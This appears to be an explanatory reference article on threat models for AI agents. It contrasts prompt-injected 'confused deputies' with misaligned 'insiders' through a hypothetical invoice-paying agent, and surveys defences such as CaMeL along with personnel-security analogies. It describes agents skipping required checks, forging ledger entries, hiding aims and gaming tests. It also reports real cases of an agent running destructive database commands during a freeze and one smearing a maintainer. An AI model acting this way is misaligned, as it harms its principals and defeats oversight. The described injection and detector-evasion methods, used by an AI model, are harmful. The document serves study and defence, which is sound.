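# Misaligned AI as untrusted insider or confused deputy

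## Two explanations for a harmful act by an AI agent

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, so that its outputs become actions such as sending email, paying invoices or changing code. Unlike a chatbot, an agent can act on a mistake before anyone reads it. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), guidance from the US standards institute NIST and the US security agencies NSA and CISA, defines an agent as at least one generative model plus "scaffolding" software that gives the model tools and some discretion over how to use them.

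An agent acts on behalf of a person or organisation, called its principal, and needs permissions to do so, such as a login to the mail server, a key to the code repository or credentials for the bank. Its authority is whatever those permissions let it do. When an agent uses its authority to do damage, computer security already has two explanations. Either someone without that authority tricked the agent into using it, or the agent misused it of its own accord, as a dishonest employee might.

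The choice between the two explanations matters because defences start from a threat model, a statement of who or what might cause harm, with what access and aims. A shop that fears burglars buys a better lock, but its cashiers already have the key, so if it fears them it has two people count the till. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) describes threat models under the headings of position, knowledge, goal and persistence. For an agent whose goals went wrong in training, the entry under "position" is "none" because there is no attacker.

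### One payment, three histories

A hypothetical company lets an agent handle its suppliers' bills. The agent reads the invoices inbox, keeps the ledger and holds credentials for the company's bank account. Its instructions require someone in finance to telephone the supplier before the first payment to any new bank account. The agent pays £40,000 on a false invoice for goods nobody ordered. The money goes to an account the company has never paid before, and nobody has made the call. The bank statement shows only the payment, and at least three different sequences of events could have led to it.

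Suppose first that a fraudster put white text on the white background of the invoice, stating that finance had already phoned the supplier and wanted the bill paid today. The agent took this as a message from its own organization. This is prompt injection, in which a model treats text placed in the material it reads as an instruction. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (December 2025), David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, describes a job candidate using the same trick, hiding a line in a CV that tells the recruiter's system to approve it for interview. The trick works because the model receives the recruiter's instructions and the candidate's text as one run of words, with no built-in boundary between them, and predicts what comes next.

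The deceived agent is a confused deputy, a program that intends no harm but is led by a less privileged party to misuse its legitimate authority. The fraudster had no access to the bank account, so they used the agent's. The name comes from Norm Hardy's 1988 account of a compiler that overwrote a billing file at a user's request.

Now suppose that the invoice is an ordinary forgery that contains nothing addressed to the agent. The company has told the agent to empty the queue by five o'clock, and nobody in finance is answering the phone. The agent pays and notes in the ledger that it skipped the call to meet the deadline. This is overreach, because the agent exceeded its permission to complete an assigned task. No outside attacker directed it, and it had no separate long-term aim.

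Much overreach is less blatant because nobody wrote down the rule it breaks. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), people supervised an agent through a scripted day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the day's stated goals. Some were unrequested acts, such as phoning an airport, and others were unrequested access to private data, such as reading bank activity to help with a trip budget. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) gives the example of a request to tidy a directory of five files. A cautious agent removes the obvious rubbish and asks about the rest, while an overeager one also deletes an old-looking file that holds the only copy of the production credentials. The overeager agent is capable of the task but errs about what the user has authorized.

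In the last history, the agent wrote the false invoice itself. The account belongs to a firm that rents out computing time, which the agent has been using for a project nobody assigned it. The ledger now records a phone call that never took place. This agent is misaligned, meaning that its goals or dispositions differ from what its developer or deployer intended. It is also scheming, which means pursuing a misaligned goal while deliberately hiding it from the people in charge.

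RUSI's *We Need to Talk About the Insider Risk from AI*, a 2025 commentary by Paul Martin and Sarah Mercer, defines an insider as a person who betrays trust by exploiting legitimate access for unauthorised purposes, and proposes replacing "person" with "entity". Security practitioners often use the word more broadly, for anyone with authorised access, trustworthy or not. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026) points out that insider risk, as US agencies define it, includes harm that an insider does unwittingly. From here on, "insider" means someone or something with authorised access to an organisation's assets, and "insider risk" means the harm that access makes possible, whether intended or not.

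The terms overlap. On the broad definition, the deceived agent is both an insider and a confused deputy, since it did harm with access the company had given it. The hurried agent is arguably misaligned too, if only mildly, because it weighed a deadline against a safeguard differently than the company would have. The term "scheming" applies only to the agent that diverted money. That agent is invented, so the story does not show that real agents divert money. Pistillo and colleagues caution that misaligned behaviour in controlled adversarial tests does not necessarily carry over to deployment.

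### Why the cause changes the defence

A company that wanted to prevent the £40,000 payment could start by marking the text of every invoice as outside material, so that the model is less likely to obey it. David C counts this among the techniques that make injection harder but not impossible. Marking the text would not stop the hurried agent, whose invoice contained no instruction, or the diverting agent, which needed no instruction to act.

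Some evidence suggests that stating a task's limits more clearly reduces overreach. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a survey, reports on a benchmark of 500 harmless tasks and roughly 7,500 runs. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, took unrequested actions in 17.1% of runs when the prompt did not explicitly state the authorised scope, and in 0.0% when it did. The survey interprets this as a sign that the agent follows a sentence about scope and does not work out the boundaries from the task. That may be right, but the practical lesson for someone deploying an agent is to state the authorised scope in the prompt.

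A clearer rule does not guarantee that an agent will follow it. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) describes how a coding agent from the company Replit ran destructive commands against a live database during an explicit freeze on changes. A clearer rule is also weak protection against the other two histories. The fraudster's hidden text claimed that finance had already complied with the rule about phone calls, and the diverting agent knew the rule and forged the entry that would satisfy it.

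Pistillo and colleagues adapt the vetting and monitoring of staff with security clearances to agents that might be working against their deployer. They recommend adversarial tests in the setting where the agent will work, continuous monitoring after deployment, and control measures that prevent harm even if the agent gets past both. These measures cost much more than adding a sentence to a prompt, and a company that thought its only problem was hidden text in invoices would have little reason to pay for all of them.

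Some defences work regardless of the history behind the act. Business Standard's *Satya Nadella warns of AI insider risks, seeks stronger safety controls* gives the example of a model that is allowed to recommend a transaction but not to approve or execute it. If the bank had required a second person's approval, none of the three agents could have sent the money alone. But if that person relies on the agent's own ledger entry about a phone call, the history matters again.

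Cause also affects what happens after the loss. NIST, NSA and CISA define a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant *uninstructed* actions that compromise the limits its operator set, and their examples include unauthorised financial transactions. They count an action as instructed if the operator or an adversary directed it, including through prompt injection. The payments by the hurried and diverting agents could therefore qualify as control incidents, but the deceived agent's payment would not. NIST may divide its general advice on incident response in a similar way. It is considering one part on cybersecurity incidents involving AI and another on misuse, malfunction and unintended actions, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*.

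In the opinion piece *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, Parnes (2026) objects that the guidance leaves victims exposed. The objection has some merit, because the company has lost £40,000 in every version of the case and does not yet know on Friday evening which version it is in. One defence of the definition is that the guidance is mainly for organisations that train and evaluate highly capable agents, and that prompt injection already falls under ordinary cybersecurity practice.

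### Four questions

Four questions help tell such cases apart. They were written for this reference and don't come from any standard. The table lists the answers for the accounts agent.

| | Deceived agent | Hurried agent | Diverting agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did an outsider instigate the act? | Yes, through the hidden text | No: the forger sent a bill, but nothing in it told the agent to skip the call | No |
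| Whose goal did the act serve? | The fraudster's | The company's, badly | The agent's own |
| Did the agent recognise that it lacked permission? | No: it took the check as done | Yes | Yes |
| Did the agent hide what it did? | No | No: it noted the missing call | Yes, with a false entry |

Real cases are less clear-cut. An outsider can influence the model long before the act, for example by planting a backdoor (a hidden trigger) in it before the company buys it. NIST, NSA and CISA treat a deliberately backdoored model's actions as instructed. An outsider can also mislead the agent about its permissions without giving it a command. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026), a benchmark built on 44 real cases of agents exceeding their instructions, treats a direct command and a distortion of the apparent scope of the agent's permissions as separate malicious triggers. The fraudster's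 statement about the phone call is a distortion. The benchmark's other triggers are all ordinary pressures of delegated work.

It can be hard to tell whose goal an act served, even when the facts are known. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* describes a case in which a volunteer maintainer rejected a coding agent's contribution because an AI wrote it. The agent then searched for information about him and published a post accusing him of discrimination. The paper's taxonomy classifies this as "task overreach" because the task was to contribute code and the agent acted on a person's reputation instead. That label leaves open whether the post was a misguided attempt to get the code accepted or served some purpose that nobody had assigned.

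Whether an agent "recognised" a limit can be judged from evidence such as a line in its written reasoning that mentions the rule, or a change in conduct when the rule applies, without assuming anything about inner experience. "Permission" can mean either what the software allows or what the principal assigned. The accounts agent's credentials allow a payment to anyone, but its assignment is much narrower. *Permitted but Unauthorized* (2026) studies this gap in settings where several agents share the same infrastructure. It finds that a layer of software checking each action against the assignment blocks the out-of-scope actions and, when the agent can still succeed at its own task, prevents most of the harm. However, an agent can still misreport the state of its own task to the disadvantage of another agent. No permission check catches this, because reporting is part of the job. Similarly,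 a payment system can refuse a transfer that lacks a note of the phone call, but it cannot detect that the note is false.

The agent's own account is therefore poor evidence of whether it was hiding anything. In October 2026, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, published a set of principles, including that every meaningful action should leave a tamper-resistant record. NDTV Profit's *'AI Models Must Be Governed Like Insider Threats'* (2026) reports that the purpose is to let an organisation reconstruct events without relying on the model's account.

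### Malicious motives and malicious behaviour

"Malicious" can describe a motive, meaning that the agent aims at the harm or at something that requires it. It can also describe behaviour that matches what a hostile person in the same position would do, such as waiting until nobody is looking, falsifying a record, or trying another route after a refusal. An agent can behave this way without the motive. Suppose the payment system rejects the hurried agent's transfer because it lacks a note about the phone call, and the agent writes a false note to get the bill paid by five. The agent is still trying to meet the company's deadline, but an auditor would find forged evidence and £40,000 in a fraudster's account.

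A security planner may need to know only how an agent behaves, not why. Financial Express' *'Insider risks': Microsoft CEO demands kill switch mechanism for advanced AI models* quotes Nadella as saying that models should be treated as insider risks "not because they are necessarily malicious", but because any capable actor with access to important systems can make mistakes or fall under someone else's control, and containment has to allow for that. In Business Today's *'AI models cannot be trusted': Microsoft warns of insider threats*, Hayete Gallot, who runs Microsoft's security business, also gives a cause. She says developers train models to attain results, which often leads to reward hacking, in which a model scores well in a way its designers did not intend. Microsoft has a commercial interest in this diagnosis because it sells tools for supervising agents. NIST, NSA and CISA, which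 have no products to sell, also advise building controls on the expectation that agents will frequently find and exploit weaknesses, though they don't say why agents would do so.

Motive still helps predict behaviour that nobody has seen yet. The hurried agent is harmless when there is no rush and finance answers the phone. The diverting agent still has a use for the money then, and if the company blocks one route, it has reason to look for another. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses* claims that no evaluation before deployment can detect an agent whose goals have gone wrong in this way. That claim is true by definition, because the survey defines such an agent as one that behaves correctly under evaluation. Whether any real agent fits the definition has to be tested by experiment. Gallot wants security tools to check why an agent is doing something and whether that fits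 the intent of the task, which is at least close to asking about motive.

### The question of design

A brief on agent security from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, lists three risks together: attacks on agents, accidental harm from misaligned actions, and agents as possible insider threats. But a company can't tell from the list which defences to build first. Should it design them around the confused deputy or the untrusted insider, and does the answer change as AI models become more capable?

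A more able accounts agent might notice that an invoice looks wrong, which would help against crude fraud. But David C expects that injection may never be fully preventable, because the way language models work leaves no boundary between instructions and data. Greater ability gives the hurried agent more ways round an obstacle. ScopeBench (2026), a benchmark, measures ability and obedience separately. In each of its tasks, the agent can produce what the user asked for only by breaking a stated limit. If $R$ is the share of runs in which the agent breaks the limit at least once, its adherence is $A = 1 - R$, and ability is the success rate on the same task with no limit stated. Failure at the task is not evidence of adherence, since the agent may have broken the limit and still failed. An agent may also look obedient only because it is too weak to find the forbidden route, which a more able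 successor may find.

Greater ability mostly helps the diverting agent. Martin and Mercer predict in the RUSI commentary that AI insiders will be harder to find than human ones, because they can take in more information and spot more patterns in it. This is a judgement, not a measurement. Nadella likewise holds that more advanced systems will need more sophisticated containment. These arguments establish that a company relying on the defences it built for a gullible deputy would be badly placed to notice a capable model with aims of its own, but not that capable models will have such aims.

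## How a confused deputy is misled, and how the flaw is repaired

### Hardy's compiler

In the late 1970s, the company Tymshare sold time on its computers to outside users. One program they could run was a compiler, which translates code that people write into code a machine can execute. In *The Confused Deputy*, Hardy describes how a user got this compiler to destroy Tymshare's billing records. He calls the story "nearly true" because he changed some inessential details.

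The compiler was stored in a directory called SYSX. Users ran it with a typed command and could name a file to receive debugging output. Tymshare wanted to know which language features people used, so its staff had the compiler record statistics in a file called STAT, also in SYSX. To allow this, they gave the compiler a "home files license", which let it write to any file in its own directory. That directory also contained BILL, the file that held the billing information.

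One user learned the name of that file and gave it as the destination for debugging output. The compiler passed the name to the operating system in a request to open the file for writing. The user had no permission to write to BILL, but the operating system checked only the compiler's licence to write in SYSX and opened the file. The compiler then wrote its debugging output over the bills.

Hardy finds a problem with each of the obvious patches. The compiler can't refuse every file outside the user's own directory, because people have good reasons to send output elsewhere. It can't refuse every file in SYSX either, since some people have legitimate access there. If it refuses only BILL, other sensitive files stay exposed, and someone has to edit the compiler whenever a new one appears. The code that wrote the debugging output was correct when its programmers finished it. It became wrong,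 without being edited, when somebody later granted the licence.

He concluded that the compiler had authority from two sources. It got the user's permissions when the user ran it, and Tymshare's from the licence. It should have written statistics under the licence and debugging output under the user's permissions, but it had no way to specify which authority a request used. Tymshare tried adding a system call that let a program "switch hats", or choose which authority to use, before opening a file. The request for BILL would have failed under the user's permissions. But some applications needed more than two hats, and programs needed authority over things other than files.

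Many retellings simplify the story by giving the compiler permission to write to BILL itself. In Hardy's version, the compiler had no reason to write to BILL, and a licence for STAT alone would have saved the bills. The flaw would have remained, though, because a user could then have named STAT and wiped out the statistics. Hardy warns anyone attempting a different solution that STAT needs protection too. Least privilege, the rule that a program gets only the permissions its current task needs, limits the damage a confused deputy can do but doesn't prevent the confusion.

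### Joining the name to the permission

Anyone can type the file name "BILL", whether or not they have permission to write to that file. In *Capability Myths Demolished*, Miller, Yee and Shapiro (2003) trace the confused deputy to this separation between naming a file and having permission to use it. Usually, each file has an access control list of who may use it. A program asks for a file by name, and the system grants the request if any of the program's permissions cover it. Miller and colleagues call such authority "ambient" because the program doesn't choose which of its permissions it is using. One party can therefore name a file that the program opens with another party's permission.

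An object capability closes that gap because it is an unforgeable reference that both names a resource and grants the right to use it. (The term doesn't refer to an AI model's abilities.) Suppose Tymshare had built its system this way. At installation, the staff give the compiler a capability for STAT and nothing else in SYSX. A user who wants debugging output has to give the compiler a capability for the output file. Users hold a capability for each of their own files but none for BILL or STAT, and knowing a file's name doesn't create one. An attempt to send debugging output to either file therefore fails before the compiler writes anything, without any check for sensitive names.

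Ordinary Unix systems offer something close to this. Lecture slides from the University of Texas, also titled *The Confused Deputy*, show the same case with file descriptors, the handles that Unix gives a program for files it has open. A small launcher program with little authority opens the debugging file and passes the open handle to the compiler, so the compiler no longer has to look up a file name that a user chose.

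Giving the compiler separate permissions only partly repairs the flaw. Miller and colleagues compare these permissions to keys on a ring. A deputy that can tell its keys apart is still easy to misuse if it tries each one until the door opens. With object capabilities, each request comes with its own key, so the deputy doesn't have to search for one that works. Miller and colleagues also concede that no security model can prevent people from writing bad programs. A compiler with a bug could still use its capability for statistics to send a user's debugging output to STAT.

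### From compilers to language models

An AI agent that serves several people is a deputy in Hardy's sense. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) gives a formal definition. Let $R$ be the set of permitted pairs of subject and resource. The agent is a confused deputy when it opens a resource for a user and

$$(s_{user}, s_{target}) \notin R \quad \text{but} \quad (s_{agent}, s_{target}) \in R.$$

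In the paper's example, an employee asks an agent for everyone's salary. The employee can't open the personnel database, but the agent can, and it gives the employee the salaries.

Flaws of this kind have a conventional repair, which the security firm Quarkslab demonstrated on a mock medical assistant. The assistant could fetch any patient's history by number, so a patient could read someone else's by asking for it. Quarkslab added a line to the assistant's instructions restricting it to the logged-in patient, and the same request failed. Then the testers gave the assistant a web page with a hidden comment asking for patient 2's records, and it returned them. They fixed the flaw by changing the tool that fetched the records to take the patient's identity from the login session, so the model could no longer choose whose records to fetch. The test used an old, small model, but this repair doesn't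 depend on the model.

The accounts agent that paid the £40,000 invoice is a harder case. The company is the authenticated user and may pay anyone, so the formal definition above doesn't cover the payment. The less privileged party is the fraudster, who never logs in and whose request arrives in material the agent has to read.

That material reaches the model in the same sequence of tokens (words or fragments of words) as the company's instructions. Developers can add markers to show where each part begins, but the markers are also tokens, and the model has to infer from them who is speaking. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026) finds that models make this inference using cues anyone can forge, such as writing style. The experimenters put the same command, to send out a private file, into 212 different framings, some of which stated in plain text who was supposedly speaking. These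 claims changed the model's internal representation of the command, and the more the model represented the command as coming from the user, the more often the attack worked.

David C, of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, compares this with SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into an input such as a web form. Programmers solved that problem with parameterised queries, which fix the structure of the command before the outsider's text is added, so the database engine can't interpret the text as a command. This works because a database engine treats commands and data differently. A language model doesn't, so he calls it an "inherently confusable deputy". Tymshare could have repaired its compiler by changing how it received files, but no comparable change would make a model reliably ignore a sentence it has read. He advises reducing the likelihood and impact of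 attacks, and reconsidering whether to use a language model at all where the remaining risk is unacceptable. To estimate the impact, he suggests assuming that the attacker has direct access to every tool the model can call.

This argument is about how present models work, and experiments support it so far. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) reviews tests of defences that train the model to resist injection or screen its input. In one study, attackers who knew the defence and adapted to it beat most of twelve published defences more than 90% of the time, although most of the twelve were originally reported to have attack success rates near zero. The review also cites Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.5, since superseded. With one attempt, an adaptive attacker succeeded in only 4.7% of cases, but a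 fraudster can send many invoices, and the success rate rose to 33.6% with ten attempts and 63.0% with a hundred.

*AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (2026) disputes the idea that an injection is an instruction hidden in data. Its experiments used pairs of businesslike emails that differed in one clause, which asserted authority in one version and was neutral in the other. Two of Meta's injection detectors, run on 8,400 emails, scored 0.43 and 0.59 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect discrimination. The emails contained none of the usual giveaways, such as "ignore all instructions", so the result may reflect the limits of these detectors more than the limits of detection in general. The paper's underlying point still seems right, because an invoice is supposed to influence whether the company pays, and a filter that removed that influence would make the invoice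 useless.

### Dropping privileges

If the model can't be trusted to ignore what it reads, the system around it can restrict what it may do afterwards. David C passes on a rule from an online exchange between the programmer Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes information from a party, its privileges drop to that party's. An agent that has just read email from a stranger should be able to do only what the company would let the stranger do.

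Narisetty and colleagues connect modern defences to an older formal version of the idea, an integrity model that K. J. Biba published in 1977. The model ranks data and programs by trustworthiness. A program that reads data below its level drops to the level of that data, and no program may write to anything above its current level. Both rules are necessary, because lowering a program's level does no good if the program can still send payments.

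Under the rule, an accounts agent that has read a supplier's invoice may do only what a supplier may do, which is to submit a bill and ask when it will be paid. This stops the fraud, but it also stops every honest payment, because the agent has to read an invoice before it can pay one. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) sets out the principle that once an agent has taken in untrusted text, that text must be unable to trigger any consequential action. It describes six designs that try to keep the agent useful under that constraint, mostly by separating the reading from the acting.

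The most restrictive design lets the model choose from a fixed menu of actions and never shows it the results. A customer-service bot can use this design if it only sends links. A less restrictive design, "plan-then-execute", has the agent commit to a list of actions before it reads anything untrusted. If a user asks it to send the day's schedule to the boss, it plans to read the calendar and then write to the boss's address. A hostile calendar entry can't add a third action or change the recipient, but it can still change what the email says.

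Another design gives each untrusted document to a separate model that has no tools and can return only a narrowly constrained answer. To collect the month's invoices, for instance, each model answers yes or no to whether its file is an invoice. The most a malicious file can do is get itself included, which a forged invoice could also do. A further design handles hostile text in the user's own request. The system turns the request into a database query and then deletes the original wording, so a customer's plea for a huge discount is no longer in the model's input when it writes the quote.

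### CaMeL

The other two designs in the catalogue are successive versions of one idea. In *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, Willison (2023) proposed splitting an assistant into two models. A privileged model takes the user's request and can use tools but never sees untrusted text, which is read by a quarantined model that has no tools. The quarantined model's answers go into named slots, and the privileged model can issue an instruction such as "send the contents of slot 1 to the user" without reading them.

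The split stops an injection from adding a tool call, but an injection can still corrupt a value that a planned call will use. Suppose a user asks the assistant to send Bob a document, and Bob's address is in the notes from a meeting. The quarantined model has to read the notes to find the address. If an attacker has written in the notes, the quarantined model may return the attacker's address, and the privileged model will send the document there because it can't see the address. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) reproduces a leak of this type in a formal model of agents with this split.

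Debenedetti and colleagues, at Google and ETH Zurich, built CaMeL to close this hole, and described it in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains how it works. The planner, which is the privileged model, sees only the user's request and writes a short program in a restricted form of Python. For the accounts agent, the program might look like this (the example is invented):

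```
invoice = read_next_invoice()
bill = ask_quarantined_model("Find the account and the amount", invoice)
pay(account=bill.account, amount=bill.amount)
```

An interpreter, which is conventional software and not a model, runs the program line by line. It labels every value with where the value came from and who may see it. A value derived from another inherits its label, so `bill` counts as coming from outside because `invoice` did. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the labels against a policy. The company's policy might allow payments only to accounts from its own register of suppliers, and require a person's approval for any other. The fraudster's account number is labelled as coming from the invoice, so the interpreter pauses the payment and requests approval. The hidden sentence about a phone call never reaches the planner, and the interpreter doesn't follow instructions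 contained in the invoice's text.

CaMeL is short for "capabilities for machine learning", where "capabilities" means the labels. Hardy's capability is itself the permission to write to a file, whereas a CaMeL label is information that a separate policy checks. Both keep the thing used together with the authority behind it, so a name or an account number can't reach the tool with somebody else's authority.

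The main result comes from AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 simulated office, banking and travel tasks. Narisetty and colleagues report that, with CaMeL in place, an agent running on OpenAI's o3 solved 77% of the tasks under attack, compared with 84% without it, and no injection within CaMeL's threat model succeeded. The agent used nearly three times as many tokens with CaMeL. For a payments system, the lower success rate and higher bill would be modest drawbacks.

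Later work suggests that how much CaMeL limits an agent depends heavily on the type of task. Li, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentDyn*, point out that only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan after seeing something new. They built 60 tasks that all require this, such as a purchase where the checkout page tells the agent to log in first. GPT-4o without any defence solved 53% of them, and attackers succeeded in 38% of the attack cases. With CaMeL, no attacks succeeded, but none of the four models in the main comparison completed any tasks. This is roughly what the design implies, since CaMeL fixes its program in advance. A company would have to work out how many of its own jobs require changing the plan midway. Paying routine invoices probably doesn't. DRIFT, a related defence that lets a validator amend the plan as the agent works, solved 30% of the tasks with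 GPT-4o and let through under 1% of the attacks.

CaMeL also doesn't prevent every injection. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends the design to groups of agents, states that untrusted data can't add a branch to the planner's program but can influence which branch runs. Suppose the program tells the agent to pay a supplier an agreed fee if the delivery report confirms arrival, and otherwise to ask finance. The fee and the account both come from the company's records, so their labels are clean. But the supplier wrote the report, and can trigger the payment by falsely stating that the goods arrived. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) calls this "branch steering" and demonstrates it on agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen, where a fake button can send the agent down a dangerous path that was already in its plan. CaMeL has a strict mode that is meant to prevent this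 by also labeling whatever depends on such a choice, though *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* leaves that mode out of its formal analysis.

Somebody also has to write the policies and keep them current, and Willison worries that users who are constantly asked for approval will start approving everything. CaMeL doesn't try to stop an injection from making a summary misleading, which matters if a manager then acts on the summary. Narisetty and colleagues add that most of the reported success of CaMeL and similar defences comes from tests against fixed sets of attacks, the same kind of test that made the earlier defences look strong. They work for a company that builds competing tools on the same principle, so they had no obvious reason to play down the principle's results.

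### What the confused-deputy model assumes

All these repairs assume an outside attacker. In the threat model that Narisetty and colleagues describe as standard, the attacker controls some of the text the agent reads and knows how the defence works, but can't alter the language model or the software that enforces the policy. Reducing the agent's privileges to those of a hostile party also assumes that there is one. The accounts agent that skipped the phone call to meet a deadline had read nothing hostile. A policy on new bank accounts might still have stopped that payment, but tracing the source of the agent's instructions would have led back to the company.

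The repairs also depend on tracing each request to the right party. In Hardy's case, the operating system could check the user's identity, but CaMeL's labels are reliable only if the first label on each piece of text is correct. Most systems trust whatever the user types, so if someone in finance pastes a paragraph from a supplier's email into a request, the system gives the supplier's words the company's authority. Sometimes it isn't clear whose instructions the agent should accept. A shop that tells an agent to log in is an outsider, but the agent should do what it says.

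Finally, the deputy has to be faithful. Hardy's compiler had no motive to overwrite the billing file and would have written the debugging output anywhere the user was entitled to put it. Capabilities protect the file because the compiler uses each one for its proper purpose. CaMeL treats the quarantined model as completely untrusted, but it lets the planner write the program on the assumption that the planner is trying to do what the user asked. A planner with aims of its own could write a program that satisfies every policy but serves those aims instead of the user's.

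## Insider-threat practice and how far it fits an AI system

An employer can't assume that every member of staff is loyal. A finance clerk needs access to the bank account to pay the bills, and the same access would let the clerk steal. Governments and companies have worked on this problem for decades, in a field called personnel security. Martin and Mercer (2025) write in *I'm Sorry Dave* that many of the field's customs have only a limited empirical basis. Martin used to run the British government's authority on personnel security.

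### Who counts as an insider

The US government's definitions appear in the National Insider Threat Task Force's *Insider Threat Program Foundational Documents* (2011), a collection built around a 2011 executive order and a 2012 national policy. An insider is any person with authorised access to a government resource, such as a building, a network or a file. The insider threat is the danger that this person will use the access, "wittingly or unwittingly", to harm US security. The definition covers both an official who sells secrets and one who accidentally leaves them on a train. CISA's *Defining Insider Threats* is equally broad and covers "malicious, complacent, or unintentional acts".

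Britain's National Protective Security Authority (NPSA) adopted the broad definition of "insider" later, in May 2023. It had previously reserved the word for a person who exploits, or intends to exploit, legitimate access for unauthorised purposes. It now uses the word for anyone who has, or once had, authorised access to or knowledge of an organisation's resources. NPSA explained that people with legitimate access also cause harm by accident, and that most definitions elsewhere were already based on access rather than malice. It now uses "insider threat" for an insider who intends or is likely to cause harm.

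The change in the British definition determines whether a confused deputy is an insider. Hardy's compiler had authorised access to the billing file and accidentally destroyed it. If "person" can include a program, the compiler fits the American definition and the current British one, but not the old British one, which required an unauthorised purpose. The accounts agent that followed instructions hidden in an invoice may even be an "insider threat" in NPSA's sense, since an agent that reads mail from strangers and sometimes follows instructions in it is likely to cause harm whatever it intends.

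The broad sense of "insider" describes only an agent's access, so a company that says it will treat its agents as insiders has said little about which failure it fears. Martin and Mercer use the word in the narrower sense of someone who betrays trust, and observe that under NPSA's new definition literally everyone is an insider. Their usage is clearer for an agent with aims of its own. The broad usage helps a company remember that a well-meaning agent can also empty an account.

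### Negligent, malicious and compromised insiders

Practitioners commonly sort insider incidents by cause. Ponemon Institute's *2026 Cost of Insider Risks*, a survey of 354 organisations, attributes 53% of incidents to careless or negligent staff, 27% to malicious insiders and 20% to credential theft, in which an outsider steals an employee's login, often with a deceptive email. The hurried accounts agent that skipped the phone call resembles the negligent employee, and the agent that diverted money resembles the malicious one.

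The deceived agent has a less exact human counterpart. A thief with a stolen password can log in and act alone, but the fraudster with the invoice never logged in and needed the agent to make the payment. Infosecurity Magazine's *Cost of Insider Incidents Surges 20% to Nearly $20m* describes the employees in this third group as "outsmarted". An outsmarted employee is closer to a confused deputy, particularly if they make the transfer themselves after reading an email that falsely claims to be from the boss.

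Incidents caused by malicious insiders were no more expensive on average than those caused by negligent ones, at about $742,000 and $747,000 respectively. But these figures are weak evidence. DTEX, a security vendor, sponsored the survey, and every organisation in it had suffered at least one insider incident, so the results don't show how common such incidents are. Ponemon Institute's *2022 Cost of Insider Threats Global Report* (2022) describes the method's limits at the time. The sample was not scientific, so margins of error don't apply, and it probably leaned towards companies with mature security programmes. Respondents estimated costs for four weeks, and the institute scaled the estimates up to a year.

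The 2022 edition also covers only incidents that the organisation detected. Malicious employees are more likely than negligent ones to plan how to hide what they did, so the true share of malicious incidents is probably higher than the recorded share. Martin and Mercer argue more generally that organisations underestimate insider activity because they treat a lack of evidence as proof that there is none. The survey's categories describe people, so its percentages cannot be used as estimates for AI agents.

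Two American cases show how different deliberate insiders can be. Robert Hanssen, a senior FBI official with authorised access to counterintelligence data, passed that data to a hostile state and escaped detection for decades. Terry Childs, the principal engineer of San Francisco's fibre-optic network, had legitimate administrative access and denied the city control over parts of the network. Pistillo and colleagues cite both as examples of harm that began with access the employer had granted. Hanssen's usefulness to his handlers depended on secrecy, whereas Childs's conduct could hardly have stayed secret, because the city would soon have noticed that it couldn't administer its network.

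### Vetting

Martin and Mercer divide personnel security into measures that an organisation applies before it trusts someone, measures it applies afterwards, and foundations such as governance that support both. They list the measures for people beside counterparts for AI systems, and most of the measures applied afterwards have the same name in both lists. But whatever makes a measure work on people may not be present when an organisation applies it to an AI system, even if the name is the same.

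Employers vet applicants by checking their identity, criminal record, education and previous jobs, and sometimes their debts and associates. They assume that past conduct predicts future conduct and that a person in trouble is easier for an adversary to recruit. Martin and Mercer accept that none of these checks maps directly onto an AI system, and offer analogies instead. A model card, the document in which a developer describes a model's purpose and test results, serves as a CV. A buyer can ask what data the developer trained the model on and what reputation it has among other customers. A body such as the UK's AI Security Institute could keep a register of wrongdoing by AI systems, the closest equivalent to a criminal record. Researchers have also given models personality tests, with patchy results.

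Such a register would in one way be more informative than a person's record. Copies of one version of a model are identical, so misconduct by a copy at one company is evidence about the copies everywhere else. But a vendor can change a model, unlike a person's upbringing, and the evidence then goes out of date. Martin and Mercer warn that an upgrade may get less scrutiny than the original deployment, and that a vendor can alter part of a system without its customers knowing.

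Testing gives the defender a real advantage. Martin and Mercer suggest that, with enough resources, it might be possible to evaluate a language model in a day, because it never tires and testers can automate the work. Suppose an agent would make a forbidden payment in one out of every thousand situations of a certain kind. Testers who run 3,000 such situations have about a 95% chance of seeing it happen at least once, since

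$$1 - 0.999^{3000} \approx 0.95.$$

They can also repeat a situation with one detail changed, such as whether anyone in finance answers the phone. An employer can't do this with a job applicant, who would remember the first interview.

The calculation assumes that the agent behaves in the test as it would at work. An agent that could tell a test from real work might pass all 3,000 tests, and running more wouldn't help. Martin and Mercer recommend keeping evaluations private so that bad actors can't game the results. Keeping them private may also make a test harder for the agent to recognise.

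Most known human insiders became threats only after they joined, so vetting before hiring could not have caught them. A model that acquired a bad disposition in training already has it before deployment. Testing at that stage can therefore reveal a problem that usually doesn't exist yet when a recruit is vetted, if the tests can elicit it.

### Separation of duties and the two-person rule

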